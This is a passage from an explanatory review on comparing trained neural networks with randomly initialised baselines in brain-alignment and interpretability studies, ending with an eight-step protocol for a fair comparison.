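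Architecture and training interact in this way in real networks. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) tracks how well networks match brain recordings during training. Architectures with more built-in structure, such as ResNet, start with a better match, and the gap shrinks as more general designs learn from data. The ranking of architectures can also depend on what the networks are trained to do. *One Network Doesn't Rule Them All* (2022) presents evidence that architectures chosen for training with labels do not reliably suit training without them, so an architecture has no single trained score for its untrained score to correspond to.

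Even for one architecture, the share of performance credited to it depends on the reference point. On NORB, a network with random filters reached 95.2% accuracy, and the trained network whose design it used reached 96.1%. The random network thus achieved 99% of the trained network's accuracy. It also achieved 88% of the trained network's improvement over a support vector machine alone, which reached 88.4%. But the trained network made almost a fifth fewer errors than the random one.

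The score of a network with random kernels also reflects training as well as architecture. Its readout is trained on labels, and earlier researchers often arrived at its design by training many networks and keeping the best.

### When a trained network scores no better than a random one

When a trained network and a random one score about the same, either training did not change the property being measured or the measure can't detect the change. For instance, trained and random transformers get similar interpretability scores, but this is not evidence that the transformers learned nothing in training.

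*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to photographs in a dead fish. It uses probes, which are simple readouts trained on a language model's activations, to compare a trained model with 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early transformer, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For grammatical categories such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

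The grammar probe detected an advantage for the trained model over the random copies in the middle layers, so the test can find one. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because random layers pass on much of what the embeddings already contain, and the comparison measures only the trained model's advantage over that starting point. No comparable result shows that the sentiment test can detect an advantage, although the trained model's lead over the random copies grew in the later layers.

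A measure can also be easy to satisfy. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026), a revision of the study in which a small untrained network matched human V1 better than its trained copy, reports a rank correlation of 0.053 for the untrained network. The luminance of each picture, a single number, reaches 0.054 on the same recordings. Both reach the lower noise bound of 0.051, so reaching it is weak evidence that the network's filters resemble those of V1.

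A measure's sensitivity may depend on a detail of the test. When Korznikov and colleagues let a probe use five autoencoder features instead of one, the partly random autoencoders came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones. The soft-frozen version sometimes preserved the language model's ability to predict text better than a fully trained standard ReLU autoencoder did.

### When a random network scores above chance

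If an untrained network scores above chance, its architecture, input and readout are together enough to produce that score. This doesn't show that a trained network or a brain gets its score in the same way.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a toy network with an input X that is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B that both copy X, and an output that is 1 if A or B is 1. An explanation that uses only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that uses only B. The two explanations make different predictions only when someone intervenes on the units. If an experimenter holds B at 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only A predicts 0. Matching scores on ordinary inputs therefore can't show which mechanism a network uses, and trained and untrained networks differ in many more ways than these two explanations do.

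Untrained networks also have number units, but Nasr and Nieder point out that neurons in real brains represent the middle of the number range more evenly than these units do. Face units in random networks often lost their preference on new pictures. Arguing for a shared mechanism requires a second property that the score did not already guarantee, such as transfer to new images, the pattern of errors, or the effect of switching units off.

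### Choices that change the baseline

The scale of the initial weights hardly affected the face units of Baek and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues saw only minor differences between five common initialisation schemes. In Leutenegger's study, however, two of the four learning rules started from weights about 2.4 times larger than those of the untrained network, so comparing them with that network mixes the effect of learning with that of the starting scale.

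**Normalisation and preprocessing.** These can reverse a result. In a reanalysis that Leutenegger reports in a revision note, the untrained network led the trained one in V1 by 0.030. After standardising each unit's responses to a common scale, the trained network led by 0.011. A readout fitted by ridge regression also favoured the trained network, while measuring Euclidean distance between response patterns preserved the untrained network's lead. Picture size mattered as well: the lead appeared at 224 × 224 pixels and vanished at 32 × 32, the size used in training. The note withdraws the paper's central claim as not robust. (The revision also gives the trained network's accuracy on new CIFAR-10 pictures as 75.0%, because earlier versions had reported accuracy on the training pictures.)

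**Fresh, shuffled or resampled weights.** Shuffled weights, which Song and colleagues used, keep the trained values, but resampled weights can keep far more of what the network learned in training. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) measured how the trained weights in each layer vary together, then drew new Gaussian weights with the same covariances. On CIFAR-10 this network reached 85% accuracy, or 89% with a retrained classifier, compared with 92% for the original. The covariances carried most of what the original had learned, so such a network can test whether the exact weights matter but not whether training does.

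For transformers, the corresponding choice is whether to keep the trained embeddings, as Heap and colleagues did in one of their versions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Using the trained embeddings alone, it explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. A baseline with random embeddings would have removed the geographic information that the trained embeddings already contain.

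More random filters make a readout more accurate, as in the CIFAR-10 results. Resampling also depends on width, because the covariances were enough only in wide networks.

The readout and its training data can matter more than any other choice, since a random network without a trained readout classifies at chance. Random filters do better relative to learned ones when the training set is small, which probably helped them on Caltech-101.

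**The number of random draws.** *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) compares pretrained networks with random copies on brain recordings, using four random draws for each architecture. Scores varied more between draws for random ResNet and VGG networks than for a random vision transformer, but their averages stayed below the scores of the pretrained versions. The scores used to compare designs in architecture search vary with the batch of images as well as the weights. In *Variation Matters*, Rumiantsev and Coates (2025) replaced averaging with a rank test, preferring one design to another only when its repeated scores were significantly higher. This improved the search in more than 80% of the cases they tried.

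The spread in accuracy between random draws can be informative. In *Trainless Model Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*, Gracheva (2021) measured the accuracy of completely untrained networks, including the output layer, over 100 random draws. By symmetry, every design's average accuracy is at chance, so the average cannot be used to rank designs. But designs whose accuracy varied least relative to its average tended to perform better after training.

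To test whether a trained network beats the random ones, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a simple count. Score B random networks in exactly the same way as the trained one, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With five random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17, so even a trained network that clearly outperforms all five can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold. With 20, the smallest is 1/21, or 0.048. Using 20 takes little compute because none needs training, although each may need its own readout.

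### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. State the claim, and choose the baseline that tests it. Use fresh weights to ask whether the result needs training, and add shuffled weights if the size of the trained weights might explain it. Keep trained embeddings only if the question concerns the layers above them.
2. Give both networks the same architecture, width, input size and preprocessing. Train their readouts on the same examples, and tune each readout separately with the same effort.
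3. Report chance, the score of the raw input, and the score of a trivial statistic such as luminance. For brain recordings, add the noise ceiling.
4. Use at least 20 random draws and more than one training run. Show the spread of the scores as well as the average.
5. Include a case in which the measure is known to detect learning. Without one, a tie between trained and random networks is uninterpretable.
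6. If the analysis selects units or layers, select them on one set of images and test them on another that differs in content and style.
7. Decide on the normalisation and the distance measure beforehand, then repeat the analysis with reasonable alternatives. Report any that reverse the result.
8. Give the trained and untrained scores of every architecture side by side. Do not convert them into percentages due to architecture and to learning unless training adds about the same amount to each.
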